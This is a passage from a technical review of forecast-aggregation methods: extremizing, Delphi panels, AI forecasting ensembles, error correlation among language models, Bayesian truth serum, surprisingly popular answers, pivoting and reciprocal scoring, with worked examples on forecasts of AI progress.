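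Low probabilities bring a further problem. Suppose the public evidence gives an event only a 10% chance, and two forecasters with separate evidence each arrive at 20%. Each one's evidence has raised the odds from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. Applying both factors gives odds of about 0.56, or a probability of 36%. Extremizing with b = 2 and a = 0 gives 6%, which is a move in the wrong direction. For n forecasters who start from the same probability π and otherwise have independent evidence, the correct values are

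b = n and a = −(n − 1) · logit π.

Here *a* is 2.2. Extremizing forecasts of an AI catastrophe therefore requires knowing what probability the forecasters started from, and the wide range of reference classes showed that there is no agreed starting probability for such events.

Another reason to extremize doesn't depend on separate evidence. Probabilities can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a forecaster who should say 98% can err upwards by at most two points but downwards by much more. Random errors therefore pull the average towards the middle. Peng and colleagues attribute this argument to Baron and colleagues (2014).

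### Showing forecasters the aggregate

The Delphi method, which Dalkey and Helmer described in 1963, is the oldest formal procedure for feeding a combined forecast back to the forecasters. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) follows the method's usual steps, with AI models in every role. Each panellist privately gives an estimate. A mediator sends everyone a summary, without names, of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values. The panellists revise their estimates, and after the last round the organiser combines their final answers, for example by taking the mean or median. Traditional studies stop once the panel agrees, but *An LLM-based Delphi Study to Predict GenAI Evolution* (2025), which used a panel of AI models to forecast the future of generative AI, stopped after a fixed number of rounds.

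Agreement is a poor sign of progress because a panel can reach it without anyone learning anything. Suppose the three forecasters at 1%, 10% and 40% see their mean of 17% and each move halfway towards it, to 9%, 13.5% and 28.5%. The gap between the highest and lowest has halved, but the mean is still 17%, so the panel's forecast is only as accurate as before. If the organiser shows them the median instead, they move to 5.5%, 10% and 25%, and further rounds would bring them all close to 10%. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2011 experiment by Lorenz and colleagues as finding that social influence can reduce the variety of people's estimates without making the group more accurate.

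Herding of this kind also makes it harder to choose b. Three forecasts might be close together because the forecasters' separate evidence agrees, which would justify extremizing, or because they copied one another, which would not.

Forecasters on a platform keep responding to a displayed forecast that already reflects their own entries, so the same evidence can count more than once. Suppose the two forecasters with separate sources use a platform that, for simplicity, displays only the latest entry. The first forecaster enters 80%. The second sees this, adds her own source, and correctly enters 94%. The first then returns, assumes the 94% reflects only other people's evidence, and enters 98.5% after counting his source again. If the second makes the same mistake, she enters 99.6%, even though their combined evidence still supports 94%.

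In a crowd of 1,700, no one's entry has much effect on the displayed number. The danger there is that forecasters will overreact to that number, as Morris and Shin describe people doing with public information. An organiser can limit both problems by collecting a first forecast from everyone before showing the aggregate, as in Delphi, and keeping those first forecasts for the final calculation.

Alur and colleagues measured how much an AI forecaster gains from seeing an aggregate forecast, in this case a prediction market's price. On 76 market questions, their system scored 0.085 without the price and 0.075 with it, where lower is better. The price alone scored 0.096. An earlier system that was also given the price scored 0.109, worse than the price alone. Alur and colleagues then looked for the best weighted average of their system's forecast and the price, and concluded that the price added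 nothing. But the system's forecasts in that test also scored 0.075, which suggests that it had already been given the price.

Two experiments with AI models tried to separate the effect of seeing other forecasters' reasons from the effect of seeing only their numbers. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) gave 202 Metaculus questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model made a forecast, read the others' forecasts and reasoning, and revised once. When all three had the same background information, the log loss of their median forecast (the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, so lower is better) fell from 0.501 to 0.481. With three copies of one model, it rose from 0.525 to 0.545, a change that could be due to chance. Schneider and Schramm had expected a larger gain when each model had different information, but the extra information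 hadn't clearly improved even the models' independent forecasts, so the models had little useful information to pool.

Li and colleagues designed their experiment to give each forecaster private information. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast 375 questions from Polymarket, a prediction market, with up to 30 documents per question. All three copies saw the same half of the documents, and each also saw its own share of the other half.

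| Set-up | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Divided documents, no exchange | 0.206 |
| Forecasts and reasons exchanged once | 0.178 |
| Forecasts and reasons exchanged twice | 0.196 |
| Only the numbers exchanged, once | 0.211 |
| All documents to all copies, forecasts and reasons exchanged once | 0.193 |

The pattern is consistent with reasons carrying private evidence from one copy to another and further rounds only adding herding. When every copy had all the documents, one exchange removed at least 90% of the variance between their forecasts, compared with 73% under the best division of documents. But most of the differences in accuracy between the last four rows could be noise. Over three repeated runs, the main set-up averaged about 0.189 with a standard deviation of 0.009, so the 0.178 result was a lucky run.

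Li and colleagues also argue that copies which exchange only numbers must lose information about the truth with every round. This is true of the group as a whole, which can't end up with more evidence than it started with, but individual members can gain information. In the example with two sources, the second forecaster learns everything the first one knows from the single number "80%", because she knows it comes from a separate source. Exchanging numbers is a poor way to share evidence when forecasters don't know what the numbers are based on.

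### AI forecasters that combine several runs

A language model often gives different probabilities when asked the same question twice, because its searches and reasoning vary between runs. Most strong AI forecasting systems of 2025 and 2026 therefore ask each question many times and combine the answers. In the AIA Forecaster, ten copies of a model search for news and forecast independently. A supervisor model reads their reasoning, lists their disagreements, and runs further searches to settle them. The system uses the supervisor's revised forecast if the supervisor has high confidence in it, and the mean of the ten forecasts otherwise. It then moves the result further from 50%.

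Alur and colleagues tested each part on 498 ForecastBench questions.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run | 0.118 to 0.120 |
| A model picks the best of ten runs | 0.119 |
| A model reads ten runs and writes a new forecast | 0.117 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.114 |
| Supervisor with its own searches | 0.1125 |
| Complete system, including the final push | 0.108 |
| Median of superforecasters | 0.111 |

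Alur and colleagues found that asking a model to judge the ten forecasts worked worse than averaging them, and that the model gave too much weight to outliers. A supervisor model improved on the mean only when it could look things up. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first five runs.

The final adjustment improved the score more than the supervisor did. Alur and colleagues call it Platt scaling, but in the terms used here it is extremizing, because they did not fit b to data. They set it to √3, about 1.73, a value that Neyman and Roughgarden had proposed in theoretical work. This turns 60% into 67% and 80% into 92%. When they fitted the correction to a different set of questions, the score was slightly worse, at 0.110.

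According to the report, extremizing helps here because the model hedges, for example by giving 60% when 85% would be right. The correction offsets that tendency rather than anything lost in averaging. This would explain why it works even though ten runs of one model with the same search tool share much of their evidence, which is when extremizing should hurt. A correction of this kind need not suit another model. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, a study partly from the same laboratory, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tried Platt scaling on forecasts by GPT-5.1 on ForecastBench questions from May to July 2026. Platt scaling made the Brier score 1.7% worse, while averaging ten runs made it 6.6% better.

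Yuan and colleagues got their best result by combining forecasts on different questions. For each question they generated related ones, such as its opposite or the same question with a higher threshold, and had GPT-5.1 forecast them all. The forecasts often contradicted each other. A small model trained for the task then read all the forecasts and the reasoning behind them and produced a revised set. The Brier score went from 0.152 to 0.138, an improvement of 9.3%. Without the written reasoning the improvement was only 2.7%, and a model with no special training made the forecasts 4% less accurate. This agrees with Alur and colleagues' finding that language models are poor at reconciling forecasts without some help.

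The AIA Forecaster's lead over superforecasters, 0.108 against 0.111, could be due to chance. The system's forecasts had also been extremized while the superforecasters' had not, so Alur and colleagues applied the same formula to the superforecasters' forecasts and found their system still slightly ahead over a wide range of values for b. The questions had already resolved, and about 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date, but discounting the suspect cases changed the score by less than 1%. On a harder set of 1,610 forecasts about actively traded markets, the system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. Combining the two, with one-third of the weight on the system and two-thirds on the price, gave a score of 0.106, better than either alone.

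Live tournaments avoid the problem of leaks. A team of professional forecasters beat a team of the best bots in each of four quarterly Metaculus contests from mid-2024 to mid-2025. The gap has since narrowed a lot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a survey of the field from mid-2026, reports that a bot from the company Preseen came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, behind two humans. Partway through the summer cup it was in 40th place, while two humans and two other bots from the spring top ten were still in the top ten. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck plays a large part, and Astral Codex Ten concludes that the best humans and the best bots are too close to tell apart. This is consistent with the parity ForecastBench showed in July. Metaculus has estimated that the best bot-makers improve on simple bots by about as much as nine months of progress in the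 models would. Those simple bots already read current news and combine five forecasts, so the estimate leaves out the gain from basic search and repeated runs.

There is much less evidence about forecasts of AI itself. The 1,610 market forecasts included some about AI and technology, but the overall score combines them with forecasts about politics and economics. Astral Codex Ten asked two commercial AI forecasters how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty slowing down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. The author, who hopes for such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what these systems are good at, and noted that AI experts had predicted AI better than superforecasters in the past. The more the two systems have in common, the less their similar answers confirm each other.

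### How much another model adds

If n forecasters make errors of the same typical size, averaging zero, and each pair of errors has correlation ρ, then the expected Brier score of their mean is a single forecaster's score multiplied by

(1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

If their errors were uncorrelated, averaging three forecasters would cut the Brier score to a third. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.77 among three older models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on 568 Metaculus questions. At that correlation, averaging the three models gives a Brier score about 15% lower than a single model's, the same reduction as averaging about 1.2 independent models. Adding more models with the same correlation could not bring the reduction above 23%.

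Spiro describes them as a single oracle with noise, which is an overstatement. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, and all forecasters of an event face the same outcome. The two forecasters with separate 80% sources share no private evidence or faults, yet their errors have a correlation of 0.64. So a correlation of 0.77 shows some shared evidence or bias, but much less than it seems to. The formula still holds, because averaging cannot remove the uncertainty in the event itself.

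Repeated runs of one model are much more strongly correlated. The gain that Alur and colleagues got by averaging ten runs implies a correlation of about 0.96, and the same calculation for Yuan and colleagues gives 0.93. Adding a forecast from a different model should therefore help more than adding another run of the same one. Aitchison and colleagues, at the forecasting company Mantic, tested this on 113 questions from Metaculus's bot tournament for the second quarter of 2025. With five models and five forecasts per question, they tried all 101 combinations that used at most three forecasts from any one model. The best combination used two forecasts from a model that Mantic had trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

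Grok 4 was the third most accurate of the five models, but it was the hardest to replace. The best team without it scored 1.7 points lower, on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that either could replace the other. All these differences are small. Aitchison and colleagues also chose the best team on the same questions they used to score it, so its exact membership is not very informative.

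Douven makes a stronger claim for variety among the models. A logistic regression learned a weight for each of the 15 models from 160 earlier questions. On the 94 test questions, its Brier score was 0.241, compared with 0.313 for the plain mean. The models with the largest weights tended to be those with unusual errors rather than the best scores, and nine of the 15 had negative weights. A formula that subtracts Claude Haiku's forecast from Gemini Pro's and converts the difference to a probability did almost as well, scoring 0.243.

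But that formula cannot produce a forecast below 27% or above 73%. Always forecasting 50% would have scored 0.25, so most of the improvement on 0.313 could have come from making overconfident forecasts less extreme. Only the last 0.01 or so of the improvement requires any information from the models. Market prices from each model's training cutoff were still about twice as accurate as the models.

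These results count against panels that get their variety from role-play. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), a paper on how confident one can be in the argument that an AI system is safe, uses a Delphi panel of 50 "virtual experts", all copies of GPT-4o mini, in 40 roles such as technology futurist and macroeconomist. If their errors are as closely correlated as those of repeated runs, the panel is little more informative than one forecast.

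Common errors would matter more if people copied them. Spiro looked for such copying in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd moved towards the forecasts the models would have made, but those forecasts tended to be right, and the crowd would have moved towards the truth anyway. After allowing for that, Spiro estimated that the crowd had moved 2.3% of the way towards the models' forecasts, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of that size. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after 1 February 2023, when hardly anyone had reason to trust an AI forecast.

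## Correcting a crowd by what its members expect others to say

In the earlier example, the public evidence about an AI system pointed to 2050, but the true year was 2035. The forecasters' average date was 2041, and on average they guessed that the others would say 2044.6. An organiser who collects only the dates can't tell that 2041 is too late. If she also asks each forecaster to predict the others' average, she learns that the group's forecast is 3.6 years earlier than its members expected. Shared evidence pulls people's guesses about others more strongly than it pulls their own forecasts, so the gap between the two shows which way it has pulled the forecasts. Several methods use this gap to correct the crowd's forecast without needing a track record.

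### Bayesian truth serum

The behavioural economist Drazen Prelec proposed the Bayesian truth serum in 2004 as a way to reward honest answers to questions nobody can check. Each person picks an answer from a list and predicts what share of people will pick each answer. The organiser then gives everyone a score, which is the sum of two parts:

information score = ln(actual share for her answer / predicted share for her answer)

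prediction score = sum over all answers of: actual share × ln(her predicted share / actual share).

The "predicted share" in the top line is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions. The prediction score is zero if she predicts the shares exactly and negative otherwise.

Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020), in *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, illustrate the method with the question of whether Reno, Nevada, is east or west of Los Angeles. Most of Nevada is east of most of California, so people tend to say east, but Reno is about 86 miles further west. Suppose 30% of people know this and expect 15% of others to agree, while the other 70% say east and expect 90% to agree.

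| | People who say "west" | People who say "east" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group | 30% | 70% |
| Predicted share for "west" | 15% | 10% |
| Information score | 0.98 | −0.23 |
| Prediction score | −0.07 | −0.15 |

The people who say "west" get the higher score because their answer is more common than the group predicted. Honest answers should score best because people treat their own opinion as a small sample of what others think. Someone who believes "west" will expect that answer to be more common than other people expect, so she will expect it to get the higher score. This argument holds only if the group is large, its members share a common prior, and everyone else answers honestly.

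There is little evidence that the scoring itself works. Lehmann points out that most experiments told participants that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the rule, so they tested the announcement rather than the scoring. The announcement has an effect. In one experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people who faced a hypothetical choice said they would donate 77% of their earnings. Those who were told that the scoring rewarded honesty said 47%, and people who really had to donate gave 44%. In another of their experiments, participants got no such assurance and saw only their scores after each answer. They gradually claimed to recognise fewer made-up names, which is some evidence that the scoring itself works.

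An attempt to use the method for long-range energy forecasts went badly. Experts chose among ranges for future price changes. Lehmann notes that for Australian oil prices, forecasting a rise of 11% to 25%, or of 51% or more, would have earned a high score, but forecasting a rise of 26% to 50% would have earned a negative one. The formula treats the ranges as unrelated labels, so a forecaster gets no credit for choosing a range next to a high-scoring one. Forecasts of when AI milestones will occur would have the same problem.

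### The surprisingly popular answer

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the same two questions to choose an answer rather than to score people. The organiser averages the predictions for each answer and picks the answer whose actual share exceeds its average prediction by the most. In the Reno example, the average prediction for "west" is 0.3 × 15% + 0.7 × 10% = 11.5%. The actual share is 30%, so the organiser picks "west" even though 70% of people did not choose it.

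It may seem that this works only because the people who are right know that they are in the minority. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, describe a case in which nobody knows anything of the kind. The answer is either A or B, and the two are equally likely at the start. Each person gets a hint. If the answer is A, 80% of people get a hint pointing to A, and if the answer is B, 70% still do. A person whose hint points to A gives A a probability of

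0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 53%

and votes for it. Someone whose hint points to B gives A 40% and votes for B. A therefore wins the vote whichever answer is right. But everyone knows that A's share will be either 70% or 80%, so their predictions average about 75%. If the actual share is 70%, A is less popular than people predicted and the organiser picks B. If it is 80%, she picks A. She is right both times.

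This reasoning works better for facts than for future events. People's knowledge of a state capital depends on what the capital is, but today's evidence about an election may be the same whoever wins. In that case, the method can at best find the outcome that the evidence favours.

Rutchick and colleagues tested the method on future events in three preregistered studies. The table shows the percentage of correct forecasts, with the statistical forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight for comparison. "Experts" are the people who scored highest on a knowledge test.

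| Events | Forecasters | Majority vote | Surprisingly popular | FiveThirtyEight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 216 American football games | 205 students | 53.9% | 51.4% | 62.0% |
| Same games | Experts among them | 59.0% | 60.2% | 62.0% |
| 110 US election races | 309 online workers | 79.1% | 80.0% | 86.4% |
| Same races | Experts among them | 79.6% | 82.7% | 86.4% |
| 465 basketball games | 111 people, mostly well informed | 65.9% | 67.3% | 68.2% |

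Rutchick and colleagues conclude that the method shows promise when the forecasters are experts. But for the two expert groups and the basketball forecasters combined, the method got only 12.5 more of the 791 events right than a majority vote did (a tie counts as half). That could easily be luck. Choosing the experts is also difficult. Among people who merely called themselves extremely knowledgeable about politics, the method got 71.8% of races right, compared with 77.3% for a majority vote. An earlier study of football forecasts, by Lee and colleagues in 2018, also found that a majority vote did better.

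Another limitation is that the method gives an answer but no probability. An organiser who wants to know whether the chance of some AI milestone by 2030 is 5% or 40% would learn only that the answer is "no".

### Pivoting

Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, developed a method for numbers, which they call pivoting. Each person gives a forecast and a guess at the average forecast of everyone else. Let f be the mean forecast and g the mean guess. In a large group, the corrected forecast is

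f + (f − g) / w,

where w is the weight that each person gives to her private evidence. In the AI example w is 0.6, so the corrected forecast is 2041 + (2041 − 2044.6)/0.6 = 2041 − 6 = 2035, the true year.

To see why this works, recall that each layer of guessing multiplies the distance from the shared evidence by w. If the shared evidence points to m and the truth is θ, then

θ − f = (1 − w)(θ − m)

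f − g = w(1 − w)(θ − m).

The gap between forecasts and guesses is always w times the error in the mean forecast, so dividing the gap by w gives the error.

Palley and Soll's formula also covers groups in which some people have only the shared evidence. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) restates the divisor for these groups as pw, where p is the fraction of people who have private evidence and w is the weight they give it. A divisor of 0.6 could mean that everyone gives 60% weight to private evidence, or that three-quarters of them give it 80% and the rest have no private evidence.

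The organiser usually doesn't know this number, and a wrong value can badly distort the correction. If she thought it was 0.3, she would move the forecast by 12 years to 2029, which is as far from the truth as the original 2041. In theory she can calculate it from the answers. The forecaster who said 2038 expected the others to average 2042.8, and the one who said 2056 expected 2053.6. Their guesses about the others are 10.8 years apart and their own forecasts are 18 years apart, so the number is 10.8/18 = 0.6. Real people's guesses are much less orderly, since few people can say how much of their knowledge everyone else shares.

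Palley and Soll therefore recommend a cautious version called the minimal pivot, which sets the divisor to 1. This gives 2041 − 3.6 = 2037.4. The true divisor can't be more than 1, so under the model's assumptions the minimal pivot never corrects a large group too much. Rilling proposes doubling the correction, which gives 2033.8. Rilling also proves that twice the gap is the largest fixed multiple that never makes a large group's expected squared error higher than the plain mean's.

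Peker (2022), in *Extracting the collective wisdom in probabilistic judgments*, found a way to avoid the divisor. In the AI example, a forecaster's guess of the others' average is 0.4 × 2050 + 0.6 × her own forecast, so her guess is later than 2041 exactly when her forecast is later than 2035. Suppose 84% of the guesses are later than 2041. Then 84% of the forecasts must be later than 2035, the true year, and the organiser can find that year by looking up the date that 84% of forecasts exceed. Peker developed the method for probabilities and found that it works best in fairly large groups whose members disagree a lot.

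Rilling compared these methods on data from twelve earlier experiments. The table shows how much two of the methods reduced the typical error (root mean square) compared with the plain mean in eight of those experiments.

| Task | Minimal pivot | Doubled correction |
|---|---|---|
| Biased coins, everyone sees some private flips | 29% | 30% |
| Biased coins, only some people see private flips | 16% | 27% |
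| Grocery prices | 7% | 13% |
| Calories in pictured food | 5% | 9% |
| General knowledge, easiest questions | 14% | 25% |
| General knowledge, hardest questions | 4% | 8% |
| College basketball, round of 64 | 1% | 1% |
| College basketball, round of 16 | 2% | 3% |

The coin experiments were designed to match the theory. Each participant saw some flips that were shown to everyone and some that were shown to no one else, then estimated how often the coin would land heads. The gains almost disappeared for the basketball games, the only future events among the twelve experiments. Lehmann notes that the basketball forecasters were barely better than chance, with an average Brier score of 0.232, so they may have had very little private evidence to recover. The result is weak evidence against pivoting for well-informed forecasters, but it leaves no good evidence for using pivoting on future events.

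Rilling also used the true answers to calculate which multiple of the gap would have worked best in each experiment. The best multiple was above 2 in nine of the twelve experiments and above 5 in six. Taken literally, a multiple of 5 means that people gave only 20% weight to private evidence. Another possible explanation is that people assume others think much as they do, which would make the gap too small.

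The method also can't correct an error that affects people's forecasts and their guesses about others' forecasts equally. In the coin experiments, Palley and Soll found that people's answers to both questions were too close to 50%, probably because people expect coins to be fair. The minimal pivot helped most for coins that were close to fair and least for coins that nearly always landed the same way. Extremizing should show the opposite pattern. If people hedge in the same way about rare events, pivoting will do little to improve forecasts of an AI catastrophe.

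### Giving more weight to people who expect to disagree

A person who expects others to give a very different forecast from hers may know something they don't. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) weights each person's probability by how far it is from her guess of the others' average. Suppose three people give a statement probabilities of 90%, 45% and 45%, and expect the others to average 60%, 50% and 50%. The distances are 30, 5 and 5 points, so the first person gets three-quarters of the weight. The weighted average is 79%, compared with a plain mean of 60%.

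If everyone starts from the same prior, the distance is proportional to how far a person's private evidence has moved her from that prior. The method gives no weight to a person with no private evidence, but it can give a lot to someone whose private evidence is misleading. It should therefore help on average, though not on every question.

Martinie and colleagues tested the weighted average on 500 true-or-false science statements from US school worksheets. They recruited 500 people online and excluded 41 who admitted cheating. Each of the remaining 459 judged 100 statements. When every method's results were extremized by the same amount, the weighted average beat the plain mean by 6.2 points and the minimal pivot by 3.4 points, measured by the Brier score multiplied by 100. It still beat the plain mean by 5.8 points when they extremized the mean by the amount that worked best on the other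 questions. The weighting gave no clear benefit on the easiest statements, where most people knew the answer, but it improved the score by about 9 points on the hardest.

Martinie and colleagues found no significant difference between the methods on Palley and Soll's basketball data. They suggest this was because the crowd contained no experts to weight more heavily.

A panel on AI may well contain experts, but correcting its forecast could still be a problem if everyone guesses the panel's mean correctly. In the earlier panel, split 60 to 40 between 2035 and 2100, everyone correctly guesses the mean of 2061, so pivoting changes nothing. Weighting each date by its distance from that mean gives each person in the larger camp a weight of 26 and each person in the smaller camp a weight of 39. Both camps then have a total weight of 1,560, so the result is 2067.5, halfway between their dates.

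This would happen with any two camps whose members guess the mean correctly. One person who disagreed with 99 others would get as much weight as all of them combined. The method assumes that people who expect to disagree have better evidence, but members of an AI panel may expect to disagree because they have heard each other's arguments and were not convinced.

### Using the methods on groups of language models

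Someone combining language models' answers doesn't have to ask each model what the others will say, because she can give them all thousands of questions and count how often they agree. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2025) used the models' answers to estimate, for example, how often Llama picks an option when GPT-4o has picked it, and used these frequencies in place of second-order forecasts. This didn't require knowing the correct answers to the questions.

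Ai and colleagues found that the surprisingly popular rule did worse than a majority vote in a simulation of four models, which were right 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of the time on questions with two options. The majority vote was right 85.1% of the time, and the surprisingly popular answer was right 79.9% of the time. They also proved that, if the models' errors are independent, the surprisingly popular rule never gives the right answer a larger average margin than a majority vote does.

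For example, suppose two models are always right and two others guess at random. When both reliable models pick A and both guessers pick B, the vote is tied. The reliable models always agree with each other, so their agreement is expected, and the rule lowers A's score and wrongly picks B.

Ai and colleagues fixed this by reversing the rule. For each model, they calculate how the other models would be expected to answer if it had picked a different option, and subtract that prediction from the vote instead. This favours models that often agree with the rest, and it picks A in the example. They also tried weighting each model's vote according to its accuracy, which they estimated from the agreement rates. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for a group made up of GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4.

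| Task | Majority vote | Inverse rule | Votes weighted by estimated accuracy | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two AI answers | 72.2% | 73.3% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | 89.3% | 90.0% | 90.4% | 91.0% |
| Predicting who will leave a maternal health phone programme | 85.2% | 85.8% | 85.8% | 85.3% |

The gains are about half a point to one and a half points. Only the health task resembles forecasting, and it had the smallest gain. An organiser who knew which model was best could have done better on the exam questions by using it alone.

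Both of these methods treat agreement between models as a sign of accuracy, which is risky if the models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that shared errors are more common among accurate models and among models from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right, but a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% and the best single model on 90.5%.

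Ai and colleagues looked at this problem separately, using exam questions on which at least two of their four models had chosen the same wrong option. A majority vote got 17% of these right, the inverse rule 19%, and votes weighted by estimated accuracy 25%, so both methods helped but left most of the shared mistakes uncorrected.

### Questions about AI progress

Neither these experiments nor those in Lehmann's review used questions about AI progress. The methods would be easy to try, since an organiser only has to add one question to a survey, but forecasters would need to answer it before seeing the group's average. Suppose the forecasters in the AI-date example enter their dates, see the group's average of 2041, and only then guess what the others said. They will all answer 2041, so the gap disappears, pivoting makes no correction, and the forecast is still six years too late. The same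 could happen if they had recently read a similar survey of the same people. Many AI specialists have, so their guesses about each other may reflect the surveys they have read more than the evidence they share.

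## Rewarding forecasters for predicting one another

Pivoting uses people's guesses about each other to correct their forecasts. Reciprocal scoring, which Karger and colleagues proposed in 2021, uses the guesses themselves as the forecasts. An organiser recruits forecasters with good track records, splits them into groups that can't communicate, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. The organiser doesn't need to know the true answer, so they can pay everyone as soon as the forecasts are in, even for a question about 2100.

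The hope is that a forecaster who expects the other group to look hard for the truth will do best by looking for it too. Whether that works depends on what the forecasters believe about each other.

### Several ways to agree

Karger and colleagues illustrate the problem with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can answer 0 without thinking, find a figure of 100 million in a quick search, or build a careful model, which gives 500 million. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer.

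If all three answer 500 million, none of them gains by switching, because a different answer would lose the prize. Game theorists call this an equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium if they all answer 100 million, or all answer 0. The organiser can't tell whether their shared answer is right, because she doesn't know the right answer herself.

To rule out the lazy outcomes, Karger and colleagues assume that Anna always does the careful work, that Bob and Charlie know somebody in the group does, that the prize is worth the effort, and that everyone who does the careful work arrives at the same number. They conclude that the only remaining equilibrium is the one at 500 million.

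This isn't quite right, because Bob and Charlie might both answer 0. Nobody would win then, and nobody would win if Bob alone switched to 500 million, so he has no reason to do the work. There is good reason to expect the careful answer, since it's the only one that can win anybody the prize, but Bob and Charlie still have to trust each other to give it.

Forecasters need more trust when the target is a median. If Anna is one of twelve people on a team and the other eleven copy the figure from the quick search, the team's median is 100 million. A forecaster on the opposing team therefore has to believe that most of Anna's team are working hard. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains that good forecasters who know that many of the others are weak will predict the weak answer, and everyone will converge on it. This is why Karger and colleagues want forecasters with strong records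 who know that the others have them too.

The assumption that careful people reach the same number fits questions about AI poorly. If the organiser divides the earlier panel, split 60 to 40 between 2035 and 2100, into two halves with the same mix, both halves have a median of 2035. A member who firmly expects 2100 and wants the prize should therefore answer 2035, and the organiser would see complete agreement without learning that 40% of the panel expects 2100.

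### When the honest answer is the best one

Karger and colleagues also give a formal model. Each forecaster spends effort e to get a private signal x, which equals the true value θ plus an error with variance 1/e. She then submits a forecast f and tries to keep this total as small as possible:

α(f − θ)² + π(f − f̄)² + C(e).

Here f̄ is everyone's average forecast, α is how much she cares about the truth for its own sake, π is the strength of the reward for matching the others, and C(e) is the cost of her effort. As in Morris and Shin's model, her best forecast is a weighted average of her belief and her guess about the others:

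f = (α·E[θ | x] + π·E[f̄ | x]) / (α + π).

The model assumes a flat prior, meaning that the forecasters consider every value of θ equally likely before they get their signals. Her best estimate of θ is then x, which is also her best estimate of the others' average report if they report their own signals. She therefore reports x, her honest belief. A larger prize makes her work harder, because a more precise signal brings her closer to both targets.

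Forecasters of AI don't start from a flat prior, because they have read many of the same papers and surveys. Suppose the shared evidence points to m and an honest forecast gives weight w to the private signal, as in the earlier AI example. If everyone reports m + k(x − m), the average report is m + k(θ − m), and a forecaster with signal x expects it to be m + kw(x − m). Putting this into the formula for her best forecast gives

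k = αw / (α + π(1 − w)).

With a flat prior, w = 1 and k = 1. With any shared evidence, a prize makes k smaller than w, so every report is closer to m than the forecaster's real belief. This is the overreaction to public information that Morris and Shin found. In the AI example, it moved the average from 2041 to 2043.6 when forecasters cared equally about the truth and about matching each other. Forecasters who care only about the prize would all report 2050, whatever their private evidence.

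A larger prize can also reduce effort. The value to a forecaster of becoming slightly less uncertain about θ is proportional to

(α + πk)² / (α + π).

With a flat prior this equals α + π, so it grows with the prize. When w is 0.6, it grows a little at first, but once π is more than 1.25 times α it is lower than with no prize. When π is nine times α, it has dropped by more than half. If the other forecasters make little use of their private evidence, a forecaster's own research does not help much in predicting them.

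The size of the distortion depends on α, which nobody has measured. People who forecast for fun or for a reputation may care a lot about being right, in which case the distortion is small.

### Rewarding agreement brings out common knowledge

The result for forecasters who care only about the prize is a special case of a more general result. In *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, Waggoner and Chen (2014) studied schemes in which two players answer the same question and earn more the closer their answers are. The best-known example is an online game in which two strangers type labels for the same picture and score when their labels match. A birdwatcher who sees a picture of a woodcock does better to type "bird" than "woodcock", because the other player may not know what a woodcock is.

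Something is common knowledge if both players know it, both know that they both know it, and so on. Waggoner and Chen prove that, for any question, there is an equilibrium in which both players give the right answer according to their common knowledge, and each would do worse by giving any other answer.

They also prove that, when nobody can check the answers, no payment scheme can guarantee anything better without assumptions about who knows what. This is because an expert may be matched with people who know nothing. Their answers don't depend on what she has learned, so the answer that pays her best doesn't either. Nearly all such schemes also have equilibria in which the answers contain no information, such as one where everyone gives an answer they agreed on beforehand.

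Waggoner and Chen analyze a game in which two players each report an average and lose the squared distance between their answers. They use Samet's theorem to prove that repeatedly working out what the other player will say leads to the common-knowledge answer. With yes-or-no answers, the same reasoning can lead to an answer that both players know is false.

Suppose an AI lab will miss a milestone in case A (40% likely) and reach it in case B (35%) or case C (25%). Maya can tell whether it is case A, so she knows whether the lab will succeed. Tom can tell only whether it is case C. They win a prize if they agree.

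If Maya answers truthfully, Tom should say "miss" whenever he has ruled out case C, because there is then a 53% chance of case A, in which Maya says "miss". But when Maya knows that the lab will succeed, case B has a 58% chance, and Tom will say "miss" in that case, so she should say "miss" too. Since Maya then says "miss" in every case, Tom should do the same. They always agree and win, even in case C, where both know that their answer is wrong.

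### A test against real outcomes

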